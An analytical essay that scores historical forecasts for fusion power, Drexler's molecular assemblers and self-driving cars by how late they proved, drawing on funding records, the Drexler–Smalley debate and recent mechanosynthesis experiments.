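Homi Bhabha, the physicist who led India's atomic programme, made the first famous forecast in August 1955, as president of a United Nations conference in Geneva. In his speech, reprinted in a commemorative booklet from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA 2008), he predicted that within two decades "a method will be found for liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner". Some scientists thought this highly optimistic, according to Time's *The Atomic Future* (1955), but he insisted he was being conservative.

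The IAEA has since called Bhabha's forecast true "in some sense". If any controlled fusion reaction counts, it may have come true by 1958, when James Tuck of Los Alamos reported that a device called Scylla was probably producing one. That would make the lag ratio about 0.15. But Bhabha had fusion electricity in mind. Time's *Monster Conference* (1958) reports that he stood by his estimate of 20 years from 1955 for it, and on that reading the ratio is at least 3.6.

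Bhabha was also something of an outsider to fusion research, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were conducting in secret. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission and knew about the American work, replied that fusion was a long-range project.

Britain made its fusion programme public in January 1958. Its largest machine, ZETA, had produced large numbers of neutrons, which can come from fusion but also from other processes. John Cockcroft, the head of British nuclear research, began the press conference cautiously, but under pressure from 400 reporters he said he was "90 percent certain" that the neutrons came from fusion. Less than four months later, the team had to announce that the neutrons came from instabilities in the hot gas, as ITER's *Sixty years ago* (2018) recounts.

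Cockcroft had been more cautious about dates. He told reporters that fusion power would take at least ten years and might take 50, and that "twenty plus" was the most reasonable guess, according to Time's *Toward H-Power*. His central guess now has a lag ratio of at least 3.4, and the 50-year end of his range passed in 2008.

After the best evidence for fusion was withdrawn in May, experts still spoke of about 20 years, but now only to find out whether fusion power was feasible. Closing the second Geneva conference that September, Cockcroft agreed with Peter Thonemann, who led the work on ZETA, that breaking even might well take ten years. It would then take at least ten more to learn whether an economic power station was practicable.

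Some outsiders were more hopeful than the insiders. Hansard's *Controlled Thermonuclear Reactions* records the minister R.A. Butler suggesting to Parliament that Cockcroft had perhaps "erred" on the side of modesty. Some insiders were more pessimistic. Edward Teller, who had worked on the hydrogen bomb, guessed in Geneva that success would not come before the end of the century, and he was right. (The foreword to the IAEA's booklet credits him with the opposite prediction, but this account comes from Time, which was reporting from the conference.) An IAEA official wrote in a memo that month that specialists already knew industrial fusion to be "very far away". Bhabha's forecast of 20 years, the one people remember, was at the early end of what physicists were saying.

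### The 1976 plan

In the late 1960s Soviet physicists reported much better results from the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped magnetic chamber, and after the oil crisis of 1973 the American government started to spend heavily on fusion. The most careful forecast of the period is the U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976). Its planners described five levels of funding and dated a demonstration reactor for all but the lowest:

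| Path | Funding | Demonstration reactor | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Level of effort | An arbitrary level, to build basic understanding | Perhaps never | No total |
| II. Moderately expanding | Growing, but new projects wait for money | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III. Aggressive | Ample, within reason | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV. Accelerated | Seldom the main constraint | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
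| V. Maximum effective effort | Every reasonable request met at once | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Path IV costs less than the slower paths II and III because it would involve fewer years of staff and running costs. Only the crash programme costs more than those two.

The planners also allowed for a little technical trouble. In path III, the reference case they worked out in detail, a demonstration reactor would come in 1995 if early tokamak results were good and in 2005 if they were disappointing. If results were poor all round, the planners would stop and reassess, and they gave no date for that case. Among the cases with dates, technical results could therefore shift the reactor's date by about ten years, while funding could shift it by 15 or prevent the reactor altogether.

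The money didn't come. PPPL's *OFES and DP Budgets for Fusion, 1953-2002*, a table from the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, lists what the government spent each year. Converted to 1978 dollars, magnetic fusion received about $4.6 billion from 1978 to 1998, or 30% of what path III required. The shortfall came mostly in the later years:

| Period | Path II | Path III | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
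| 1978 to 1984 | $2.5 billion | $4.0 billion | $2.2 billion |
| 1998 alone | $0.7 billion | $0.7 billion | $0.1 billion |

For seven years, the programme received nearly 90% of the funding required by the path to a reactor in 2005. After that, its budget fell almost every year, while all the paths to a reactor required more money.

Stephen Dean chaired the group that wrote the fusion plan. His *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004) describes how Congress turned it into law in 1980, as a 20-year, $20 billion programme, just as the energy crisis was ending. The government never carried out the law's provisions. In 1990 an official panel set a new target of 2025, assuming that the yearly budget would rise from $318 million to $620 million by 1996, but Congress provided $244 million that year.

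If the condition is ignored, path III has a lag ratio of at least 2.3. It would be fairer to treat the forecast as void, since nobody ran the programme it described. The planners did make one prediction about a programme roughly like the one that followed. They said a practical fusion system might never be built, and so far none has been.

### Was it only money?

Fusion researchers still defend the old forecasts this way. In *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*, Paz-Soldan, director of Columbia University's fusion centre, writes that governments funded the work at a "sub-critical level" for much of the time. This defence can't be tested on the 1976 plan, but it implies that fusion projects that did receive their funding should have kept to their schedules.

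One such case came five years before the plan. Richard Post, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, offered predictions that he called "those of an optimist, but I hope not those of a fool". In Post (1971), *Fusion*, he expected the first applications in the 1980s and the economic benefits in full swing by 1990, provided that budgets rose and engineering work grew. According to PPPL's figures, spending on magnetic fusion rose almost sevenfold after inflation between 1971 and 1977, and stayed near that level until 1984. Post could reply that funding was then cut midway through the decade in which he expected applications. But by then the increased funding had lasted longer than the five years he had called critical, and no application was in sight.

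The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton is better evidence in the planners' favour. The 1976 plan listed it as the first tokamak that would burn deuterium and tritium, and the government later built it. The planners expected it to start in mid-1981, and it started in December 1982, which gives a lag ratio of 1.3.

The National Ignition Facility did worse. This multi-billion-dollar laser at Livermore crushes a pellet of fuel to make it ignite. It escaped the cuts because it also serves nuclear weapons research. Federal spending on this kind of fusion grew about two and a half times after inflation between 1995 and 2000, while the magnetic programme shrank. In 2004 Dean reported that the facility aimed to ignite a pellet around 2010, but the campaign to do it ended in 2012 without success. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) records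 that a shot on 5 December 2022 finally released 1.5 times the laser energy that went in. Ignition therefore came 18 years after Dean's report instead of six, a lag ratio of 3. Under a looser definition of ignition, which a shot met in August 2021, the ratio would still be 2.8.

After the laser passed the threshold, its gain rose quickly, reaching 4.13 by April 2025. That figure counts only the light that hits the target as input, and it is still far below the roughly 100 that a power plant would probably need.

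ITER is the largest test. It is a tokamak under construction in southern France, designed to reach a gain of 10, and it grew out of a summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985. Lack of money did hold it up in the 1990s, when its members could not agree to go beyond a design. But they signed a treaty in 2006 and have paid for construction since. Their target for running it on deuterium and tritium has moved like this:

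| Schedule set in | Target for deuterium-tritium operation | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2027 | 17 |
| 2016 | 2035 | 19 |
| 2024 | 2039 | 15 |

Over 14 years, ITER's target date slipped by 12 years. If the project meets its current target, the 2010 forecast will have a lag ratio of 1.7. Misshapen large parts and cracked cooling pipes caused some of the delay. The latest revision added about €5 billion to the cost. More money at the start might have prevented some of these problems, but ITER's members were not severely underfunding it.

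The three fusion projects that received their funding took, or will take, between 1.3 and 3 times as long as promised. This is a small sample, and a research machine is easier to build than the first power plant. But the results suggest that a shortage of money explains much of the delay since 1976, and that full funding would still not have produced a reactor in 1998.

The defence has another weakness for anyone who has to act on a forecast. The 1976 planners wrote that funding was "finally decided by others", so they left it out of their prediction. A reader who wanted to know whether there would be a reactor by 1998 had to put it back:

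chance of a reactor by 1998 ≈ chance of full funding × chance of success if funded

If a fusion programme had a 50% chance of being fully funded and a 50% chance of working if it were, its overall chance of success would be 25%. A physicist may be the best judge of whether it would work, but no better than anyone else at predicting its funding, which depends on oil prices and elections. A generalist who doubted the 1998 date because Congress seldom funds a 20-year programme in full would have been right without knowing any plasma physics.

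The main forecasts, with their lag ratios in December 2026, are:

| Forecast | Predicted wait | Lag ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Bhabha, 1955: fusion electricity | 20 years | at least 3.6 |
| Cockcroft, January 1958: fusion power | "twenty plus" years | at least 3.4 |
| Thonemann, September 1958: breaking even | 10 years | 6.4 |
| Post, 1971: first applications | up to 18 years | at least 3 |
| 1976 plan, path III: demonstration reactor | 22 years | at least 2.3, but condition not met |
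| US panel, 1990: demonstration reactor | 35 years | at least 1, but condition not met |
| National Ignition Facility, 2004: ignition | 6 years | 3 |
| ITER, 2010: deuterium-tritium operation | 17 years | 1.7 if it meets its current date |

Thonemann's ratio uses the 2022 laser result, but no magnetic machine of the kind he worked on had broken even when Wurzel and Hsu published their 2025 compilation. The minimums for a power plant get smaller down the table largely because the later forecasts have had less time to fail, so the decrease isn't evidence that forecasters improved.

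### Progress while the dates were wrong

Physicists track fusion with the triple product, which is density times temperature times confinement time. A simple energy balance shows why. In a steady plasma (the electrically charged gas that the hot fuel becomes), the heating has to equal the heat that leaks out. Leaving out radiation, the formula that Wurzel and Hsu give reduces to

*nTτ* = 12*T*² ÷ [(0.2 + 1/*Q*) × ⟨σv⟩ × ε]

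Here *n* is the density, *T* the temperature, *τ* the confinement time and *Q* the gain. ⟨σv⟩ is a measure of how readily the nuclei fuse at that temperature, and ε is the energy released by each reaction. The factor 0.2 is the fraction of that energy that heats the plasma.

At a fixed temperature, only the bracket containing *Q* changes. It is 1.2 at a gain of 1, 0.3 at a gain of 10 and 0.2 for a self-sustaining plasma, which needs no outside heating. A gain of 10 therefore requires four times the triple product needed to break even, and a self-sustaining plasma requires six times.

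According to the IAEA's booklet, the triple product has doubled every 1.8 years since the tokamak arrived. From 1970 to 1996, that rate would multiply it by about 20,000. Few technologies have improved so quickly, and people who joke that fusion is always 30 years away usually don't mention this progress.

In Wurzel and Hsu's compilation, no tokamak has beaten the triple product that TFTR reached in 1996 or the gain that the Joint European Torus in England (JET) reached in 1997. JET came close to breaking even that year. Its last campaigns, in 2021 and 2023, released more energy in total but had gains of only 0.33 and 0.37, because the physicists were preparing for ITER and weren't trying for a record. Someone who had extended the trend in 1997 would have expected a gain of 10 within about five years.

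This plateau is the best evidence for the funding defence. Physicists had raised the triple product by building larger and more powerful tokamaks, and after the 1980s nobody paid for the next one. Congress had TFTR shut down in 1997. The doubling time held only while the programme was growing and had new machines to build.

Even if the trend in plasma performance had continued, it could not have predicted when a power plant would be ready, because it leaves out whether the walls can survive the neutrons, the supply of tritium, and the time a plant spends under repair. Wurzel and Hsu warn that these factors matter as much as energy gain. The forecasters of the 1970s were right that the plasma would improve enormously, but their dates also depended on solving these engineering problems.

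### The companies' dates

Private companies now make the boldest forecasts, and several of their early dates have already passed:

- Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which grew out of MIT in 2018, planned to have its tokamak SPARC running by 2025 and later moved this to 2027. If it succeeds then, the lag ratio will be about 1.3.
- Helion said in 2021 that its machine Polaris would demonstrate net electricity in 2024. That year ended with the machine only just complete. Helion has also contracted to supply Microsoft with power from 2028.
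- TAE Technologies' chief executive said in early 2019 that commercial fusion was about five years away. The company now aims for the early 2030s, and the ratio is already at least 1.6.
- General Fusion announced in 2021 that a demonstration plant in England would operate in 2025. In 2023 it put the plant aside to build a smaller machine in Canada first.

These delays are modest next to Bhabha's, but the promises are recent and most concern test machines, not power plants.

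Published measurements show how far some companies still had to go. Breaking even takes a triple product of roughly 10²¹ in the units physicists use, at a temperature of about 200 million °C. The results that Wurzel and Hsu had collected by August 2025 allow a rough comparison:

| Company | Triple product | Fraction of break-even | Years to break even at the old doubling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokamak Energy | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 1/160 | 13 |
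| Zap Energy | 1 × 10¹⁸ | 1/850 | 18 |
| General Fusion | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 1/26,000 | 26 |

Zap's figure depends on an assumed confinement time, and none of the three was at the full temperature. The last column uses the 1.8-year doubling time from the tokamak's best decades, so it is a rough estimate based on past progress. A company can beat it by making one large jump, as Commonwealth is trying to do with SPARC. Companies have also chosen less proven designs because they hope these will make cheaper power plants.

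Researchers in the wider field expect commercial fusion later than fusion companies do. *Is fusion too late?* (Spitzer, Pelzer and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts' estimates of the remaining wait fell from over 50 years in the early 2000s to about 20 in the 2020s. The expected date therefore moved from the 2050s to the 2040s, rather than staying 30 years away. A growing number of companies promise competitive power in the 2030s, about a decade sooner. Paz-Soldan takes a middle position, writing of a "decadal timescale" for pilot plants but adding that this is not a promise of fusion in exactly ten years.

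Spitzer and colleagues also tried to infer what investors believe. They modelled Europe's energy system to 2100 with and without fusion and treated the savings as the prize for success. If investors put in only what the prize is worth to them on average, then

implied chance of success = money invested ÷ savings if fusion succeeds

In most of the paper's scenarios, the implied chance of success was below 20%. The paper projects investment of €42 billion by 2035, which would imply a 20% chance if successful fusion saved €210 billion. The lead author works for a fusion company, Marvel Fusion, so she had no obvious reason to want a low number. But the method probably understates investors' confidence, because the savings would go largely to people who buy electricity. An investor who expects to collect only a quarter of the savings would invest a quarter as much at the same odds.

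## Nanotechnology and the molecular assembler

Nanotechnology now means almost any work with matter at the scale of nanometres (billionths of a metre). When the American engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the word in the 1980s, he meant machines that would build objects by bringing reactive molecules together one at a time, at precise positions set by a program. He called such a machine a molecular assembler. For decades there were no assembler experiments by which to measure progress, whereas fusion physicists could measure how close they were to a working reactor. The assembler's promoters and working chemists also disagreed about whether it was possible, which made it hard to discount insiders' predictions because it was unclear which group were the insiders.

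### A machine that builds with molecules

In *Molecular engineering*, Drexler (1981) started from living cells, which already build things molecule by molecule. He proposed that engineers could design new proteins, make machines out of them, and use those machines to position reactive molecules with atomic precision.

Chemists at the time couldn't predict how a natural protein would fold, which looked like a serious obstacle. Drexler answered that a designer needn't understand every protein. There are about 10¹³⁰⁰ possible chains of 1,000 amino acids, so even if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, designers would have about 10⁶⁰⁰ to choose from. Because protein machines would need water and moderate temperatures, he wanted them to build a second generation of machines from stiffer materials that could work in extreme heat or cold and at low pressure. He gave no date, and warned that it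 would be foolish to underestimate the time and effort required.

Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described the assembler for a wide audience. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle compare it to an industrial robot that holds molecules and controls when and where they react. A single assembler would be too slow to be useful. At Drexler's assumed rate of a million atoms a second, it would need 19 billion years to put together 12 grams of carbon. But Drexler estimated that a machine able to copy itself would contain fewer than 150 million atoms. To be safe, he allowed for a billion, which the machine could assemble into a copy in 1,000 seconds. If every copy did the same, the population would double 36 times in ten hours and reach about 69 billion.

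Stain-resistant trousers, one of the early products sold as nanotechnology, are made without molecular assemblers. Manufacturers treat the fabric in bulk and don't choose where each molecule goes.

### Dates for the assembler

In 1991 Drexler and two co-authors wrote that "no one knows" when molecular nanotechnology will arrive. Their chapter, available as the Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, explains that physics can be used to predict how a molecular machine will behave but not how long people will take to build it. Ventura (2026), in *Engines of Creation at 40*, treats this answer as a reason not to ask whether Drexler missed a deadline. That is too generous to Drexler, who gave dates elsewhere.

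In 1993 he told Wired magazine to expect "remarkable results around 2015", according to Elon University's collection of old predictions. He expected devices to shrink to molecular size and a million supercomputers of the day to fit in a pocket. According to a later critic, he also predicted in 1995 that complete assemblers would exist by 2026. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was similarly hopeful in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* (2003), where he expected molecular assembly to be helping to overcome poverty and disease by the 2020s. Two years later he named 2025 as the most likely year for advanced nanotechnology to appear.

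| Forecast | Date given | Predicted wait | Lag ratio in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 1993: molecular-scale computing devices | about 2015 | 22 years | at least 1.5 |
| Drexler, 1995, second-hand: complete assemblers | 2026 | 31 years | at least 1 |
| Kurzweil, 2003: broad benefits from molecular assembly | 2020s | up to 26 years | at least 0.9 |
| Kurzweil, 2005: advanced nanotechnology appears | 2025 | 20 years | at least 1.05 |

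These minimums are low because the predicted waits were long. The forecasts also come from two people with similar outlooks, so they count as little more than one forecast. Kurzweil turned 77 in 2025, which fits the conjecture that people predict hoped-for technologies will arrive just within their own lifetimes, but one case is not enough to test it. Even the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded to prepare society for advanced technologies, has asked whether this kind of manufacturing always seems to be about 20 years away.

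The best-known chemist in the debate said that assemblers would never work. His forecast has no lag ratio because it gives no date. A working assembler would prove him wrong, but the forecast can't be proved right, however many years pass without one.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

That chemist was Richard Smalley of Rice University, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, which are hollow cages of carbon. Drexler's book had drawn him into nanotechnology, and he campaigned for a national research programme. In Scientific American in September 2001, he raised two objections to assemblers:

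- **Fat fingers.** A chemical reaction depends on many neighbouring atoms as well as the ones that join. To control them all, an assembler would need many fingers, and fingers are themselves made of atoms, so they wouldn't fit into the space.
- **Sticky fingers.** An atom may bond to the finger that is holding it and refuse to let go.

Drexler replied with an open letter, which appears with three further letters in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). He called Smalley's argument about fingers a straw man. His assemblers would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours and so don't need to be held individually. He argued that because enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without fingers, an assembler could too.

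Smalley accepted that enzymes do precise chemistry, but argued that assemblers that worked like enzymes would need water and couldn't make silicon, steel or most other materials used in modern technology. If assemblers worked without water, he said, Drexler was relying on a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries", and he asked Drexler to explain it.

Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together, instead of the random motion in a liquid that ordinary chemistry relies on. Keeping other molecules away would prevent most unwanted reactions. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, the designer would change the molecules or the angle of approach, or choose a different target. He expected suitable molecules to allow a million or more steps a second, as reliably as switching in a computer.

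Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together would certainly cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, because all the nearby atoms also have to move in the right way. He had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

The argument about fingers was the weakest part of Smalley's case, since enzymes work without them. His question about the length of the list was much better, and only experiments could answer it. Drexler had described a way around the water problem in 1981, which was to use machines that need water to build machines that don't, but he couldn't point to anyone who had taken the first step. Smalley went too far when he treated the lack of a working strategy as a sign that the idea couldn't work, because such a lack is good evidence only that a technology is a long way off.

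Drexler made a similar point by citing Smalley's own earlier remark that scientists who call something possible tend to expect it too soon, but that those who call it impossible are "probably wrong".

### The 2006 review

Drexler's letters called for an independent review, and Congress requested something close to one. The resulting report, the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), evaluated the government's nanotechnology programme and also considered manufacturing by molecular assembly. The committee heard from promoters of molecular assembly as well as mainstream scientists. Phoenix (2005) notes in *Developing Molecular Manufacturing* that the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which favoured taking the idea seriously, presented a paper at the committee's request.

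The committee concluded that one could calculate what such systems might do in theory, but couldn't reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency they would eventually achieve, or which line of research would lead to them. It recommended funding research that could produce experimental demonstrations and connect them to the theory.

This verdict counts against both sides. If nobody can predict the error rate or the route, forecasters have no sound basis for naming 2015 or 2025, and critics have not shown that assemblers are impossible. Armstrong and Sotala later took a similar view of AI, advising much less certainty about any date.

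The National Research Council used computing and communications, which had taken 20 to 40 years to develop from basic research, as a rough guide for nanotechnology in general. But both of those succeeded, so we can't use them to estimate how likely the assembler is.

### How the word changed its meaning

Drexler wrote in 2003 that he had introduced the term "nanotechnology" in the mid-1980s, although the Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi had used it earlier for very precise manufacturing. By 1991 Drexler and his co-authors were warning that people had begun to apply the term to "very small microtechnology", and that this would cause considerable confusion.

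The National Nanotechnology Initiative, which the US government set up in 2000, made the broader meaning of "nanotechnology" official. It coordinates research on understanding and controlling matter at the nanoscale. By 2005, eleven agencies were reporting about $1.1 billion a year in such research, hardly any of which required an assembler. Drexler renamed his own goal "molecular manufacturing" to distinguish it from this broader field.

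For a while, both fields benefited from sharing a name. Keiper (2003), in *The Nanotechnology Revolution*, blamed much of the confusion on scientists and engineers who used one name for both. The New Atlantis (2004) went further, arguing that politicians thought they were investing in Drexler's vision, while the industry's spokesmen had far more modest aims. According to the Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, scientists wanted to keep their distance from that vision because they didn't want the public to expect miracle machines they couldn't see how to build, or to blame them for dangers they considered impossible.

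A change of definition can make a failed forecast seem fulfilled. Take a hypothetical forecast from 1986 of "nanotechnology within 20 years". Scientific American's *How far are we from realizing practical benefits from nanotechnology?* defines the field broadly, as covering anything with a dimension below 100 nanometres, and reports a projection that mass-produced chips would reach about that size around 2005. On that definition, the forecast has a nearly perfect lag ratio of 0.95. If the forecaster meant assemblers, the ratio is at least 2 and rising.

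Drexler also changed what he was predicting. He first imagined swarms of microscopic assemblers, and later a desktop factory, about the size of a microwave oven, that would turn industrial chemicals into finished products. A fair scorer has to judge a forecast by what it meant when it was made and ignore later redefinitions, even the forecaster's own.

Makers of much larger machines have also used grand language. In October 2026 Atomic Machines announced a "Matter Compiler", and its founder, Holden (2026), described the mission as "universal command of matter". Popa (2026), in *Atomic Machines exits stealth with $250M and a 50-microsecond switch*, reports that the company has raised $250 million. The features of its products measure microns, so each is thousands of atoms across.

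### The trillion-dollar market

In 2001 officials at the US National Science Foundation forecast that nanotechnology products and services would be worth $1 trillion a year worldwide by 2015. Unlike the assembler forecasts, this one had a number and a deadline. Whether it came true depends on what one counts as a nanotechnology product or service.

In an invented example, companies sell a billion phones for $600 each. Every phone contains $60 worth of chips with features smaller than 100 nanometres and $1 worth of a specially made nanomaterial.

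| What counts as the nanotechnology market | Value |
|---|---|
| The nanomaterial | $1 billion |
| The chips | $60 billion |
| The whole phone | $600 billion |
| Products that an assembler built | $0 |

Measurements of actual sales also depend on which products are counted as nanotechnology. Chipmakers sold about $335 billion worth of semiconductors in 2015. Counting all of them gets a third of the way to $1 trillion before phones, cars or drugs are included, even though the chip industry was shrinking its circuits long before the initiative began. The total is far smaller if only nanomaterials are counted.

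The forecasters hadn't settled this in advance, and it was still unsettled five years later. In 2006 the National Research Council found it too early to estimate nanotechnology's economic impact, because nobody had collected the data or developed the measures. In any case, a trillion-dollar total would not show whether Drexler was right.

### What exists in 2026

Researchers have made progress along several of the routes that Drexler and his colleagues described:

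| Achievement | How it resembles the proposal | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular machines | Parts of a molecule move on demand | They aren't combined into a programmable system that builds things |
| DNA structures | Strands fold into a planned shape | They assemble themselves in liquid, and stability and large-scale production remain difficult |
| Designed proteins | This was the first step in the 1981 paper | No protein machines have built the stiffer second generation |
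| Atom placement by probe | A machine chooses where a bond forms | It has placed or removed only a handful of atoms at a time |

Drexler's 1981 reasoning about designed proteins has held up well. In *DNA Origami Pushes Nanotechnology Toward Smarter Medicine and Electronics*, Dam (2026) describes uses of folded DNA in sensing, drug delivery and electronics, as well as the obstacles in the table.

Probes come closest to the assembler's central operation. In 1990 physicists at IBM spelled the company's name with 35 xenon atoms, but the atoms weren't bonded in place and would have drifted away if warmed. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory can now manipulate individual molecules. Forming strong bonds at chosen places by mechanical force alone is harder, and the best recent results come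 from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa.

In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) describe standing small tool molecules upright on a silicon surface. Each molecule has three legs and a reactive tip protected by an iodine atom. They remove the iodine with a voltage, turn the voltage off, and lower a flat silicon probe towards the tip until a bond forms. They then pull the probe away. Depending on which bond breaks, the tool either takes an atom from the probe or leaves some of its own atoms on it. In 27 of 28 trials, the tool removed the hydrogen atom the researchers had chosen.

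In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used the method to add carbon atoms in pairs. They arranged nine pairs in an X and, in other trials, extended some pairs into chains of four atoms. Success rates for different steps ranged from 84% to 97%. They worked at 4 kelvin, or −269 °C.

These experiments bear on the 2003 debate. They use no water or enzymes, and the sticky tool does let go, so mechanical chemistry in a vacuum is possible for at least a few reactions. They also support Smalley's view that the outcome depends on fine chemical detail. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports that one tool left carbon on bare silicon in only 54% of attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. When the team replaced one germanium atom in the tool with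 carbon and shortened its legs, it removed silicon in all 163 attempts. This is what Drexler meant by choosing different reactants, but very few reactions work so far.

The success rates also provide what the field lacked for decades, a rough measure of the remaining distance. If each step works with probability *p*, and nobody repairs mistakes, then

chance that *n* steps all work = *pⁿ*

Cowie and colleagues placed a first carbon pair correctly in 93% of attempts. At that rate, the chance of a flawless structure falls to about half after ten steps. A machine with Drexler's billion atoms, added one at a time, would need a failure rate of about 0.7 in a billion to have the same chance, roughly 100 million times lower than the experiment's 7%. Even 163 successes in 163 attempts would show only that the failure rate is probably below about 2%.

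Correcting errors would make the target much easier to reach, as Drexler pointed out in 1981, and Blue and colleagues have achieved a first version of this by picking up stray silicon atoms. The experiments are also far slower than the million atoms a second Drexler assumed, because the experimenters stop to take a new image after each small movement of the probe. Nobody has used a probe to build another probe.

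### Who were the insiders?

If insiders are people who work on the technology they are forecasting, Drexler, Merkle and Freitas were insiders and most chemists weren't. But for many years the promoters' work consisted of calculations and computer models. The chemists weren't trying to build an assembler, but they knew from daily experience how often molecules fail to react as planned. According to *Nanotech Engines of Hyperbole*, written seven years after Drexler's book, even sceptical chemists admitted that his molecular bearings and gears would work if someone could push the atoms into place, though they doubted that anyone could.

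Asking only the people who worked on assemblers would have strongly favoured optimistic answers, because chemists who thought the idea impossible had no reason to join them. Drexler and Smalley also each had a stake in the debate. Drexler chaired an institute devoted to preparing for the technology. Smalley directed a $33 million nanotechnology centre, according to MIT Technology Review, and worried that talk of dangerous replicators would threaten public support for research.

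None of the promoters' deadlines that have passed produced an assembler, so the chemists' skepticism has so far been the better guide to dates. It was reasonable to expect an assembler much later than the promoters did, but anyone who concluded that such chemistry could never work was wrong about at least its first steps, which a team including Merkle and Freitas has now carried out.

Drexler could answer that nobody ran the coordinated engineering programme he said the goal required. Defenders of the 1976 fusion plan make a similar argument, but its planners had specified a budget for each date. Drexler attached no such condition to his forecasts, so a scorer still has to count them.

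## Self-driving cars

Unlike fusion power plants and molecular assemblers, self-driving cars now carry paying passengers, so some forecasts about them have a final lag ratio. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, provides more than half a million rides a week with nobody at the wheel. Yet nearly every company that set a date for such a service missed it, and some gave up. How late they were depends greatly on how one interprets their promises.

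### What counts as self-driving

With driver assistance, the car steers and brakes, but a person has to watch the road and take over when it makes a mistake. This is level 2 on a scale from the professional body SAE International. At level 4, nobody in the car needs to watch, but the car works only within limits that the company sets, such as a mapped part of one city. A level 5 car could drive itself anywhere a person could. The software that Tesla sells to car owners is still level 2, despite the name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Waymo's cars are level 4, and no level 5 car exists yet.

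The levels don't measure scale. A pilot with ten cars and a service with 10,000 can both be level 4, though only the second would change how people get around a city. The levels also cover only the people inside the car, while Waymo employs remote staff who can help when a car has trouble. For that reason, Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that "it is not autonomous driving". The forecasts of the 2010s were mostly about removing the driver, so remote help shouldn't count against them.

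### What the insiders promised

The best-known forecasts came from company leaders. The exception in this table is Chris Urmson, an engineer who ran Google's project.

| Date | Forecaster | Words | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | "You can count on one hand the number of years" until people can experience this | 2017 |
| 2015 | Chris Urmson, Google | "committed to making sure that doesn't happen" (his son needing a driving licence) | 2019 |
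| December 2015 | Elon Musk, Tesla | "complete autonomy in approximately two years" | 2017 |
| August 2016 | Ford | a "high-volume, fully autonomous" vehicle "in commercial operation" | 2021 |
| September 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | "a fully autonomous fleet of cars will provide the majority of Lyft rides" | 2021 |
| September 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | "private car ownership will all but end in major U.S. cities" | 2025 |
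| November 2017 | Dan Ammann, General Motors | "ready to deploy this technology, in large scale, in the most complex environments" | 2019 |
| April 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla | "next year for sure, we will have over a million robo taxis" | 2020 |

Brin spoke at Google's headquarters, where California's governor had come to sign a bill on testing driverless cars. According to the Mountain View Voice (2012), Brin expected Google employees to try the cars within a year and the general public to get them "several years after that". Chea's Associated Press report on the same event, *California governor signs driverless cars bill* (2012), recorded a looser forecast, that the cars would be commercially available within a decade.

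The date Urmson gave in his TED talk, *How a driverless car sees the road*, is closer to a goal than a forecast. He said it was hard to predict how soon the technology would come out because the problem was so complicated. He then showed a picture of his sons, the elder of whom would be old enough to drive in four and a half years.

Korosec (2015) notes in *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years* that Musk had given a more cautious estimate of five or six years only 15 months earlier. Established carmakers were then expecting 2025 to 2030, according to Leftlane News' *Musk*, but within two years Ford and General Motors had announced much earlier dates. The older consensus has held up better than the later forecasts.

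Ford planned to produce self-driving cars in large numbers but restrict where they would drive. The car would have no steering wheel or pedals, according to *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021* (Durbin, 2016), but Ford described it as level 4, which means its self-driving can be limited to a certain area. Ford's chief executive, Mark Fields, spoke of "a predefined area" when he repeated the plan in January 2017, according to *Ford Wants Its Own Fully Self-Driving Car by 2021* (Lui, 2017).

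Lyft made the most ambitious predictions. International Business Times' *Lyft president predicts 'majority' of its rides will be in self-driving cars* quotes Lyft president Zimmer's forecast that most of the company's rides would be in self-driving cars, and Los Angeles Times' *Lyft president predicts a driverless future, says Tesla has it all wrong* (2016) covers his forecast for car ownership. In its slides, Lyft also predicted a billion autonomous electric rides a year by 2025.

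The Drive's *GM Wants to Launch a Full-Scale Autonomous Ride-Sharing Service in 2019* quotes Ammann, GM's president, as saying the company would be ready "if we continue on our current rate of change". The planners of the 1976 fusion programme also attached a condition to their forecast, but theirs was funding, which Congress controlled. GM's condition was that its cars would keep improving as fast as before. That doesn't excuse the miss, because the rate of improvement was what an investor needed GM to forecast.

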